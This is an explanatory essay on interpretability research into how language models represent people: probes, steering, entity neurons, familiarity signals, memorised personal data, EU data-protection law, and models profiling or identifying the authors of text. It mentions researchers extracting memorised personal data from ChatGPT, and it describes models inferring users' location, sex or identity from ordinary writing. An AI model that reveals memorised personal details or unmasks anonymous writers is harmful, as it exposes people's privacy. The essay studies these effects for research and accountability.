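# Do language models represent the people and harms in their training data?

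## What would count as representing a person?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, on text that people wrote. People write mostly about people, so much of that text describes what somebody did, what they believed, or who hurt them. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines what happens inside such networks, offers ways to check what they learned from this text. Philosophers have argued over which internal patterns count as "representations". Evidence that a model represents people would not by itself show that it cares about them, because a program could represent people in great detail without caring about any of them.

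### Predicting the next word

Given the fragment "Maria broke her leg on the stairs, and she is still waiting for", a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), by the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, describes the computation in stages. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, and at this point the list for "waiting" depends on that word alone. Then, layer by layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers at "waiting" come to reflect who is waiting and what happened to her. These lists of numbers are the model's activations. The network computes its probabilities from the last token's list in the final layer.

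In pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the word the human author wrote and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable, repeating this over an enormous body of text. In post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, people or other models rate the network's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

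A pretraining corpus contains many kinds of writing about people. News reports name the injured and the dead, novels narrate what characters privately think while saying something else, and people on forums describe their symptoms and quarrels. Court judgments set out who did what to whom, and medical case reports follow a patient from complaint to outcome. The writers knew things they did not spell out, and the next word often depends on those things. After the fragment about Maria, "painkillers" and "an ambulance" are likely and "a bus" is not, even though people often wait for buses. A model that carries the information that Maria is hurt will predict the next word better. It will do better still if it also carries information about the writer, since a lawyer and an angry relative would finish the sentence differently.

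The training objective has no term for representing people or harms. A model learns information about people because it lowers the prediction error. It might learn a general notion of an injured person, or only a set of word associations in which "leg" near "broke" makes "painkillers" more likely. The prediction score doesn't show which of these it has learned.

### Four claims about one patient

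Suppose a language model is given the sentence "Maria broke her leg on the stairs, and she is still waiting for painkillers." Someone who says that the model "represents Maria" could mean any of four things.

1. *The model holds information about her.* Its activations carry the fact that a person called Maria has an injury, and that the injury is to her leg. To show this, a researcher must be able to read the fact off the activations, on new sentences and where the wording misleads. "Maria broke the record on the stairs" has the same verb and no injury.
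2. *The model treats her as having a mind.* The sentence never mentions that Maria feels anything. A human reader supplies the pain, and supplies none for the stairs. The evidence would be a difference between the activations for Maria and for the stairs that carries over to other people and other objects, and that changes the continuation when a researcher alters it. Belief gives a sharper test. If the pharmacy has closed and Maria has not heard, a model that tracks her belief should predict that she keeps waiting.
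3. *The model marks what happens to her as good or bad for her.* Grim vocabulary is the confound here. "Maria beat Tom at chess" reports something good for Maria and bad for Tom in the same five words, so the evidence has to be a code that flips with the person in question while the words stay put. In the hospital, the needle that finally brings the painkiller should come out as good for Maria, however unpleasant needles sound.
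4. *The model acts out of concern for her.* Suppose an assistant sorts a ward's messages and moves Maria's to the top. Concern would produce that, but so would an instruction to put pain first, or a habit of writing the way considerate nurses write. A researcher would need to show that the action depends on the code for what is bad for Maria, that it persists when nobody has asked for it or will rate it, and that the assistant finds another route when the usual one fails.

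The first three can be true without the fourth. A skilled torturer knows that the victim is injured, that the victim feels it and that it is bad for them, and uses all of this knowledge.

The evidence is weakest for action. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether the models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents now carry out long plans and revise them when a step fails, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. But the user sets the goal, many sessions start with no memory of earlier ones, and a small change in the prompt can change the behaviour. If a model's apparent concern for Maria vanished whenever someone reworded the message, it would hardly count as concern.

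People use the word "empathy" in these claims in at least three senses. Cognitive empathy means working out what another being thinks or feels. Affective empathy means having or expressing a feeling that responds to the other's feeling. Concern means a tendency to act for another's good because it is good for them. These can occur separately. A surgeon may calmly set Maria's leg out of concern, while a bystander feels sick at the sight and walks away. In a language model, only the expression of affective empathy is easy to observe. A reply such as "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" expresses sympathy whether or not the model feels anything. Experiments that look for an "empathy direction" inside a model, and the dispute over whether concern can arise without anyone building it in, both depend on which sense the researcher means.

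### Reading an activation, and changing it

A real activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a toy model reads eight sentences, four about an injured person and four about an uninjured one, and produces two numbers, x and y, at the end of each. The values are invented.

| Sentence is about | Activation (x, y) | 2x + y | 2x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| an injured person | (13, 10) | 36 | 16 |
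| an injured person | (11, 6) | 28 | 16 |
| an injured person | (9, 8) | 26 | 10 |
| an injured person | (7, 4) | 18 | 10 |
| an uninjured person | (7, 7) | 21 | 7 |
| an uninjured person | (5, 3) | 13 | 7 |
| an uninjured person | (3, 5) | 11 | 1 |
| an uninjured person | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The injured sentences average (10, 7) and the uninjured ones (4, 4). Subtracting gives (6, 3), which is a *direction*, a line through the space of activations along which some property, here injury, varies. A probe multiplies each activation by the direction, number by number, and adds up the results. Only the proportions of the direction matter, so we can use (2, 1), which makes the score 2x + y. The point halfway between the two averages scores 19.5, so the probe labels anything above 19.5 "injured". It gets six of the eight sentences right, but misses the injured one at (7, 4) and wrongly labels the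 one at (7, 7) "injured". Any classifier that uses a weighted sum and a threshold in this way is a *linear probe*. Researchers often find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples instead of subtracting averages.

*Steering* adds the direction to an activation while the model is running. Adding (6, 3) to the uninjured sentence at (5, 3) gives (11, 6), the position of one of the injured sentences. The later layers then receive what they would have received if somebody had been hurt. If the model's continuation changes from "a bus" to "an ambulance", the direction affects the model's behaviour.

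*Ablation* removes the direction from an activation. The activation (11, 6) contains 5.6 copies of (2, 1), and removing them leaves (−0.2, 0.4). The activation (5, 3) contains 2.6 copies, and removing those also leaves (−0.2, 0.4). One activation came from a sentence with an injured person and the other from a sentence without one, but they are now identical, so the network can no longer use them to distinguish the sentences. If it still predicts "an ambulance" in the right places, it was not relying on this direction at this point, though the same information may be present at another token or in another layer.

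### Why a successful probe proves little

The strong form of the assumption behind probing, as stated in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), is that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can predict that property from the model's activations. But a probe is itself a learner, so it may have learned the task on its own.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. They then made up a control task in which every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word goes with which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt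 and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but could memorise far more. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second, at 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points, probably because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

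A probe for injury runs the same risk. Given enough examples, it could memorise that "fracture" and "ambulance" go with the label "injured". It would then score well on nearly any model, because nearly all models have activations that reveal which words are present.

The last column of the table shows a different problem. The eight activations spread widely along the diagonal where x and y rise together, whether or not anybody is hurt. Suppose this spread reflects how much medical vocabulary each sentence contains. A probe that discounts it can do better. The standard method multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, a matrix describing how examples vary within a class. Here it gives the direction (2, −1), so the score is 2x − y, and a threshold of 8.5 now classifies all eight sentences correctly. This direction separates the classes best, but it differs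 from the direction between their means and is an odd choice for steering. A push of the same length as before moves (5, 3) to (11, 0), where no sentence lies.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this happens in real models. In three assistant models of 8 to 12 billion weights, they compared directions ranging from the covariance-adjusted kind to the plain difference of means, for truthfulness and positive sentiment. They set steering strengths to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction had an advantage from being applied more strongly. The best probes ranked a text with the property above one without it 96 to 98% of the time, against 60 to 89% for the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference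 of means did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means in the main test, so how much worse the best probe steers depends on the property and the set-up. More consistently, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

Neither property concerns people, and the experiments measured shifts in a model's preference between answers, which may not change the answer it gives. But the result suggests that if steering a model along a probe's direction for injury has no effect, the model may still use information about injury along a direction the probe did not find.

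### When a pattern counts as a representation

Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because smoke cannot misrepresent fire. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions that distinguish representing something from only carrying information about it, and ties each condition to an experiment.

The activations must carry *information* about the property, which a probe can show by succeeding on unseen examples. The model must also *use* that information for the task. This can be tested by reducing the information, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might put 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If an intervention on grammatical number brings this to 50% each, the model was using number. If the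 model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has changed something else. In Maria's case, removing the information about who is injured should make the model about equally likely to name her or the nurse as the one who needs the painkillers, without affecting its information about her name.

The third condition is that the pattern can be wrong. Harding imagines a model that reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell, but names the doctor when "he" replaces "she". One explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. If an earlier line had established that the doctor is a woman, the pattern would misrepresent her, and correcting it should improve the answer. This condition matters for claims about people because errors about a person's sex, guilt or state of mind are among those we would most like to find and fix.

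*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's misrepresentation condition. It also objects that Harding judges whether something is a representation only relative to a particular task, when a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks. This objection seems right for representations of people. If a pattern helps a model complete medical case reports but has no effect when a user describes her own broken leg, it probably doesn't represent an injured person.

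Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions from a wider range of philosophical theories. Besides information and causal effect, they ask whether the pattern supports sensible inferences (a woman with a broken leg will not be climbing a ladder), whether relations among patterns mirror relations in the world (a sprain should be closer to a fracture than to a promotion), and whether something like selection put the pattern there. They think training meets the last condition because it keeps whatever reduces prediction error. They grant that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little.

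The main worked case is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of the board. Probes read the state of all 64 squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves in the activations, so the researchers also edited the activations to change what was on a square. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Later work found that the model also relies on a collection of rules of thumb. A representation of a person is harder to test for, because a person has no equivalent of 64 squares with a known right answer for each.

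### Does form alone give meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, hold that no result of this kind could show that a system trained only on text understands it. They define form as the observable marks of language, and meaning as the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to convey, which is about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that relation.

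Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in her place. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can only send the sort of praise that followed similar messages, because it has never come across a coconut or a rope. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help her. On this view, a model's activations after "Maria broke her leg" track how people write about broken legs but don't refer to an actual leg.

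Goldstein and Levinstein reply that an indirect connection to the world can be enough for representation. Broken legs cause people to write about broken legs, and that writing shapes the weights. A barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other; falling air pressure causes both. They add that a capable enough predictor could form hypotheses about what produced its text, much as scientists do about things too small to see. There is some small-scale evidence for this. When researchers trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process, the activations came to mirror the probabilities of the hidden states, which the networks had never observed. Goldstein and Levinstein say they have no strong opinion about the octopus itself.

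The argument also applies less widely than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, but many current models also take in images, and their post-training rewards more than prediction. Whether a pure text predictor can refer to the world remains an open question. Harding sets it aside because even a proof that models can refer to the world would not show which features of the world they represent. Researchers would still have to test whether a model's activations distinguish Maria from the stairs.

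## What do models hold about the people their data names?

A model can learn about Maria and her broken leg only from the sentence it is reading, but it has already learned facts about some other people in training. If a model continues "Joe Montana played the sport of" with "football", it took the sport from its weights, because the prompt doesn't mention it. A programmer can't read facts about Montana directly from the weights, so researchers have had to work out how a model gets from the name to the fact by interfering with the computation and checking what goes wrong.

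### From a name to a fact

Language models usually process a name as several tokens, or pieces of text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which refers to him on its own. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced names of people and things through GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using for each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Besides attention, each layer of these models has a feed-forward block, which processes each token's numbers separately.

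The model first combines the pieces of a person's name at the name's last token, where early feed-forward blocks add facts associated with the person. Geva and colleagues converted the activation there into a ranking of words, using the same step that the model's final layer uses to predict the next token. For Joe Montana in GPT-J, the top words included "NFL", "quarterback", "football" and "retired". They then measured what share of the top 50 words, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the same subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the name's token embeddings before any layer had processed them. Switching off early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2, ten layers at a time, cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

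Meanwhile, information from the rest of the prompt ("played the sport of") passes to the last token, which then draws the matching fact from the name. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking attention a few layers at a time. Blocking the last token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35 to 45%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was already the top-ranked word in the numbers that attention added at the last token. At the name, the answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting one fact from many associations.

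This account covers only prompts that the models completed correctly, and the conversion into words is approximate, especially in early layers. The process is also less fixed than the three steps suggest. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that can turn a name into a form from which the model recalls a given fact. Most layers were unnecessary, but several different sets, in different parts of the network, worked equally well. A developer who wanted a model to forget a fact about someone might therefore block one way of recalling it and leave others intact.

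### What a model keeps at the end of a name

If a model gathers what it has learned about a person at the last token of their name, the activation there might also identify the person well enough for the model to write out the full name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested this on people, places and organisations named in news text. They took the activation at the last token, fed it back into the same model without the original sentence, and added a learned signal that prompted the model to write the name. The best models, with roughly 3 to 7 billion weights, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. The best model reproduced only 9% of arbitrary three-token sequences, so models process names differently from arbitrary sequences.

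How often a name occurs in the training data mattered more than how many tokens it has. For rare names, the last token usually doesn't hold the whole name. But when Morand and colleagues also gave the model the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of names, because it could find the name in the text and copy it. For arbitrary sequences, the figure was at most 19%. So a frequent name works almost like a single word in the model's vocabulary, while the model can keep track of an unfamiliar person by referring back to the text.

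Models also represent a name partly separately from the facts about what it names. Averaging the activations of all the name's tokens made the name easier to reconstruct but a landmark's country harder to recover, so the last token carries factual information that the average dilutes. The model can also identify something without its usual name. In the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the activations at "City of Lights" yielded "Paris", and those at "landmark" yielded "Eiffel Tower".

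In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons, the units of the feed-forward blocks, that respond to one person or place. For each one, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently. In Alibaba's 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 popular entities.

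The neuron for Barack Obama also responded to most misspellings of his name. When Yona and colleagues reversed its effect and tripled it, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama dropped from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. In another test, they replaced a name with the letter X, gave X the average activation of many entities, and switched on one entity's neuron. For questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", the right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they switched on the wrong neuron. The model could already answer these questions when given the real name, and Yona and colleagues tuned the strength for each entity, which may have inflated the result.

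Changing the neuron changes what the model can recall about one person and leaves others nearly untouched, which is better evidence than a probe could give. The neuron seems to start the process that gathers the facts about Obama, rather than store them all itself. The effects were weaker in the other six models. All 200 entities were popular, so it is still unknown whether a private individual with a few mentions in the data ever gets such a neuron.

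### Familiar names and invented biographies

When a model has learned no facts about someone, it can decline to answer or make something up. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in models' activations that influence which it does. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One direction was active for known names of all four kinds, and another for unknown names. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

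Adding the "unknown" direction made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all questions, and could make it refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, instead of declining to answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" direction works partly by reducing later layers' attention to the name, which interferes with the step that extracts facts about the person. They had found both directions in the pretrained model, before anyone trained it to decline, so post-training seems to have put an existing recognition signal to a new use.

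Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2024, declines to answer by default. Features that promote "I can't answer" become active on almost any user's question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because his name suppresses the "I can't answer" features. They stay active for the unknown name Michael Batkin, and the model apologises. Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features made the model give a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

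The same mechanism can go wrong without any intervention. Haiku was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the recognition features, which held back the default refusal even though the model lacked the fact it needed. Suppressing those features eventually made the model decline. This mechanism is only part of the explanation, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

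A language model can recognize a person's name while knowing little about the person. Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. Even in the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, activations separated well-known Polish names from invented ones almost perfectly. But under strict marking, that model answered none of 42 questions about well-known athletes fully correctly. The larger models got 2, 10 and 19 right. Models would seem most likely to invent biographies of people whose names are familiar but whose lives are poorly documented.

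*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) then extended the work to twelve models from four families, including Bielik. It used the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities, at ten levels of popularity, and 240 invented names. A probe separated real names from invented ones in every model family. In the families with extra training on Polish text, the probe's score also rose with popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The correlation averaged 0.28 to 0.57 in those families, compared with at most 0.11 in the others. Model size did not explain the difference. The correlation for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.19 to 0.36 after further training on Polish, with no change in size. How finely a model grades people by fame therefore depends on which people its training text covers.

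A model whose activations distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones does not necessarily decline questions about the unfamiliar ones. Among these models, only Gemma-4-12B declined questions on its own. Subtracting a familiarity direction from its activations raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and adding the direction lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Qwen3-14B's activations also separated real names from invented ones, but it answered nearly every question confidently and was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of names. If a model's activations already distinguish unfamiliar names, teaching it to decline during post-training may be enough to reduce invented biographies, without teaching it new facts about anyone.

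### Dates, deaths and fictional people

A person's dates are easy to check, so they are a convenient test of what a model holds about that person. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) showed that linear probes could predict the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's activations, and took this as evidence that the model had learned more than superficial statistics.

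Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test on the same 37,539 figures using static word vectors, a much simpler method. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it, and no network reads the name. A probe on these vectors still accounted for 42 to 57% of the variation in year of death, because names like Æthelred are typical of their period. Llama-2 did considerably better, but mostly by putting people in the right century. Within a century, both methods ordered people poorly. Barenholtz also tested fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which carry the associations of a particular person and not just of the words in the name. On the 63% of figures that had article vectors, these matched the smallest Llama-2 on year of death.

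The result shows that a successful probe for dates is weak evidence that a model represents a timeline, because associations between words can account for most of the probe's accuracy. The same problem applies to probes for anything else that changes which words appear near a name, including whether the person is dead. Llama-2 may still represent dates and use them to answer questions.

Every figure in that dataset has a year of death, so the experiments cannot show whether a model marks a person as living or dead. The familiarity experiments also don't settle whether it marks a person as real or fictional, because their invented names are unknown, unlike a famous fictional character such as Sherlock Holmes. The closest evidence is an example from Geva and colleagues, in which the words that GPT-2 gathered at "Iron Man" included "comics" and "Marvel" alongside "armor" and "Stark". A model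 could use such words to tell that he is fictional, or it could merely associate him with comics, as it might a real comics artist. A proper test would need real people from the comics trade, characters from realistic novels, and an intervention that changes how the model answers. A model that handles reports of a death and scenes from a thriller in the same way fails to distinguish real victims from fictional ones.

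### Private people and memorised text

Most people in a training corpus are not famous and appear only in text such as a court notice, a forum signature or a leaked list. A model may reproduce that text word for word without having learned anything more general about them. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues confirmed that 604 of 1,800 suspicious outputs from GPT-2 were copies of training text. Of these copies, 46 named people in text other than news, and 32 contained contact details. One output gave a person's full name, address, phone number and email, even though this information came from a single document.

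Models are far more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that occurred once. Carlini's group found that models reproduce more of their training text when they are larger and when the prompt includes a longer stretch of the original. Someone whose address has been copied across many web pages is therefore more exposed than someone whose address is on only one, though a model may still reproduce an address that appears once.

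Post-training can hide memorised personal information without removing it. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to stop responding like an assistant, and 16.9% of the outputs they then tested contained such information. We can infer little about the assistants of 2026 from this figure, because it comes from an old model in an unusual condition. Developers have since built larger models, which tends to increase memorisation, and many remove duplicates from their data, which reduces it.

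Reciting a person's phone number is also different from representing her, although it still harms her privacy. A model that can continue her signature block only from its exact opening words may be unable to answer a question about her. By the criteria in the previous section, such a model has information about her that it can use in only one task, which is poor evidence that it represents a person.

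### Does the name refer to its bearer?

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about ChatGPT. A Norwegian man had asked the chatbot who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The complaint noyb filed makes sense only if the output was about him.

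The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen gave reasons in 2024 to think that a name produced by a language model can refer to the person who bears it. They draw on a tradition that explains what names refer to by their history. For example, all that many people believe about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which is arguably true of Richard Dedekind instead. These people still refer to Peano when they say "Peano", because they got the name from others in a chain that leads back to him. A speaker therefore doesn't need to have met the person, or to believe anything true that picks him out. Models get their names from text written by people in such chains. This argument replies directly to Bender and Koller, who treat the training data as bare form. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the words in the data have a history that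 connects them to people, whether or not a model could reconstruct it.

The weak point is the requirement for joining the chain. In Saul Kripke's original account, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as those they got it from, so someone who names a pet aardvark Napoleon is not referring to the emperor. It is unclear whether a model has such intentions, or whether being trained to use names as other people do is enough. A sceptic can also say that the model's words refer only because readers interpret them that way. This makes little practical difference to the Norwegian man, since readers would connect the accusation with him under either account.

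### Do the weights contain personal data?

European data protection law gives people rights over information that relates to them, including the right to have it corrected or erased. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model's weights contain no such information. It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and stores abstract relations among them, not data about particular individuals. On this view, the law would not cover storing a model, but it could still cover the prompts and outputs of a system built on that model.

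In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, given the means someone is reasonably likely to use, the chance of extracting people's data from it or obtaining that data through ordinary queries is insignificant.

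The interpretability results count against the Hamburg argument, at least for famous people. Names enter the model as fragments, but its early layers reassemble them and attach facts to the result. In one model, a single neuron can control whether facts about Barack Obama are available. For private people, the evidence is memorised text, and memorisation varies with the model and with how often the text occurred in the training data. The Board's test fits this variation better because it depends on what a model can output, regardless of how the weights store it.

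Courts have since reached different conclusions on a related question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that the weights of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because they did not store those pictures. Neither court decided whether weights contain personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning would be hard to limit to lyrics.

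Erasure would be difficult even if the law clearly required it. Yona and colleagues suppressed recall of one entity at a time while the model was running, without changing its weights. About a third of the neurons they tested failed the test. A developer can instead block a name in a product's outputs. That would have stopped ChatGPT from repeating the murder story, but anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

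## Do models form a picture of who is writing and who is reading?

Most of the people in a training corpus are its writers rather than its subjects, and a model predicts their text better if it infers what sort of people they are. In a chat, the user both writes the message and reads the reply, so what the model infers about her from her writing can change the reply she gets.

### Guessing the writer

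Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model trained only on text will still learn something about the people who produced it. He uses a standard philosophical account of action, in which people form intentions, including intentions to tell somebody something, from their beliefs about the world and their desires about how it should be. The training data contain only the resulting text, but one person's beliefs and desires tend to fit together, so the start of a text carries information about the rest. For example, somebody who claims to have evidence that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other opinions that most people don't.

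In terms of probability, the chance of the next word is an average over possible writers:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(writer | text so far) × P(next word | writer, text so far)

A network can get the left-hand side right without computing the right-hand side, but keeping a running estimate of the writer is an efficient way to get it right. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

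Andreas illustrated both claims with an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one list of propositions, B-type authors believe a different list, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, even where they contradict each other. Each article contains ten propositions written by a single author and doesn't state the author's type. He trained a small LSTM, an older network design, on 10,000 articles. Of the articles it then wrote, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author, which is close to the equal thirds in the encyclopedia.

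A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles, which is about the best possible accuracy. Suppose the two lists are equally long and share nothing, and each token is one independently chosen proposition. Then a perfect guesser would be wrong only when an O-type author took all five propositions from one list, which happens one time in 16. Since a third of authors are O-types, the guesser would be wrong about one article in 48, and right 97.9% of the time. When Andreas started the network from the average activation for A-type articles, it wrote like an A-type author 89% of the time and like an O-type author otherwise, so the network also used the information when writing. But it had only three types of author to tell apart, so the experiment shows that prediction can teach a model to represent types of writer, not that it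 represents any particular writer.

Real text gives similar results for narrow traits. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and setting that activity high or low controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Models also seem to respond to a writer's aims. On questions whose most common answers online are wrong, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and under 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

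### What ordinary text gives away

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) directly asked models to guess personal attributes of Reddit users. The researchers read 520 profiles, labelled up to eight attributes for each, and kept the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 85.5% right on its first guess and 95.2% within three. Its accuracy was highest for sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), 86.2% for current location, and lowest for education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for Llama-2 with 7 billion weights to 66% for the version with 70 billion.

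The cues can be slight. In an example based on the data, a commenter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove place names and other identifying details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only to about 55%. But the researchers assigned the labels using their own judgement, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could be misled by the same cues.

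*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from 208 Reddit users who displayed their age and sex beside their usernames, and filtered out comments that disclosed either directly. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, guessed correctly about 92% of the time when it read a user's whole history. Khan and colleagues' own method was less accurate, at 84.6%, but it recorded which posts each guess was based on, typically about 3% of the total. Those few posts carried much of the information, since GPT-4o recovered the attribute from them alone 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts.

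Newer models can sometimes name the writer. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished drafts, including text from her schooldays. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished work* (2026) reported that a friend got the same result on another computer, so the model was probably not using her account details. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reported that Claude also identified him from two new paragraphs on a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online.

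These tests were run by people with a lot of published writing, and the results vary. In the comments on a post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one blogger said that the later Opus 4.8 identified him from one text but, given another, had to be talked into guessing and then left him out of its first twenty names. He attributed the successes to being "pretraining-famous". A more systematic study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), found that frontier models name many human authors from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Paraphrasing the text with an AI only partly hides the author, because the subject matter still gives clues.

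### What a chat model registers about its user

A model that can profile a writer when asked may not do so otherwise. To test this, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They used language models to generate thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status.

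Their "reading" probes used a sentence added to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", which more or less asks the model for a guess. Their "control" probes used only the end of the user's own message and were nearly as accurate, so the information is present even without a request for it.

| Attribute | Accuracy: reading probe | Accuracy: control probe | Steering success: reading probe | Steering success: control probe |
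|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

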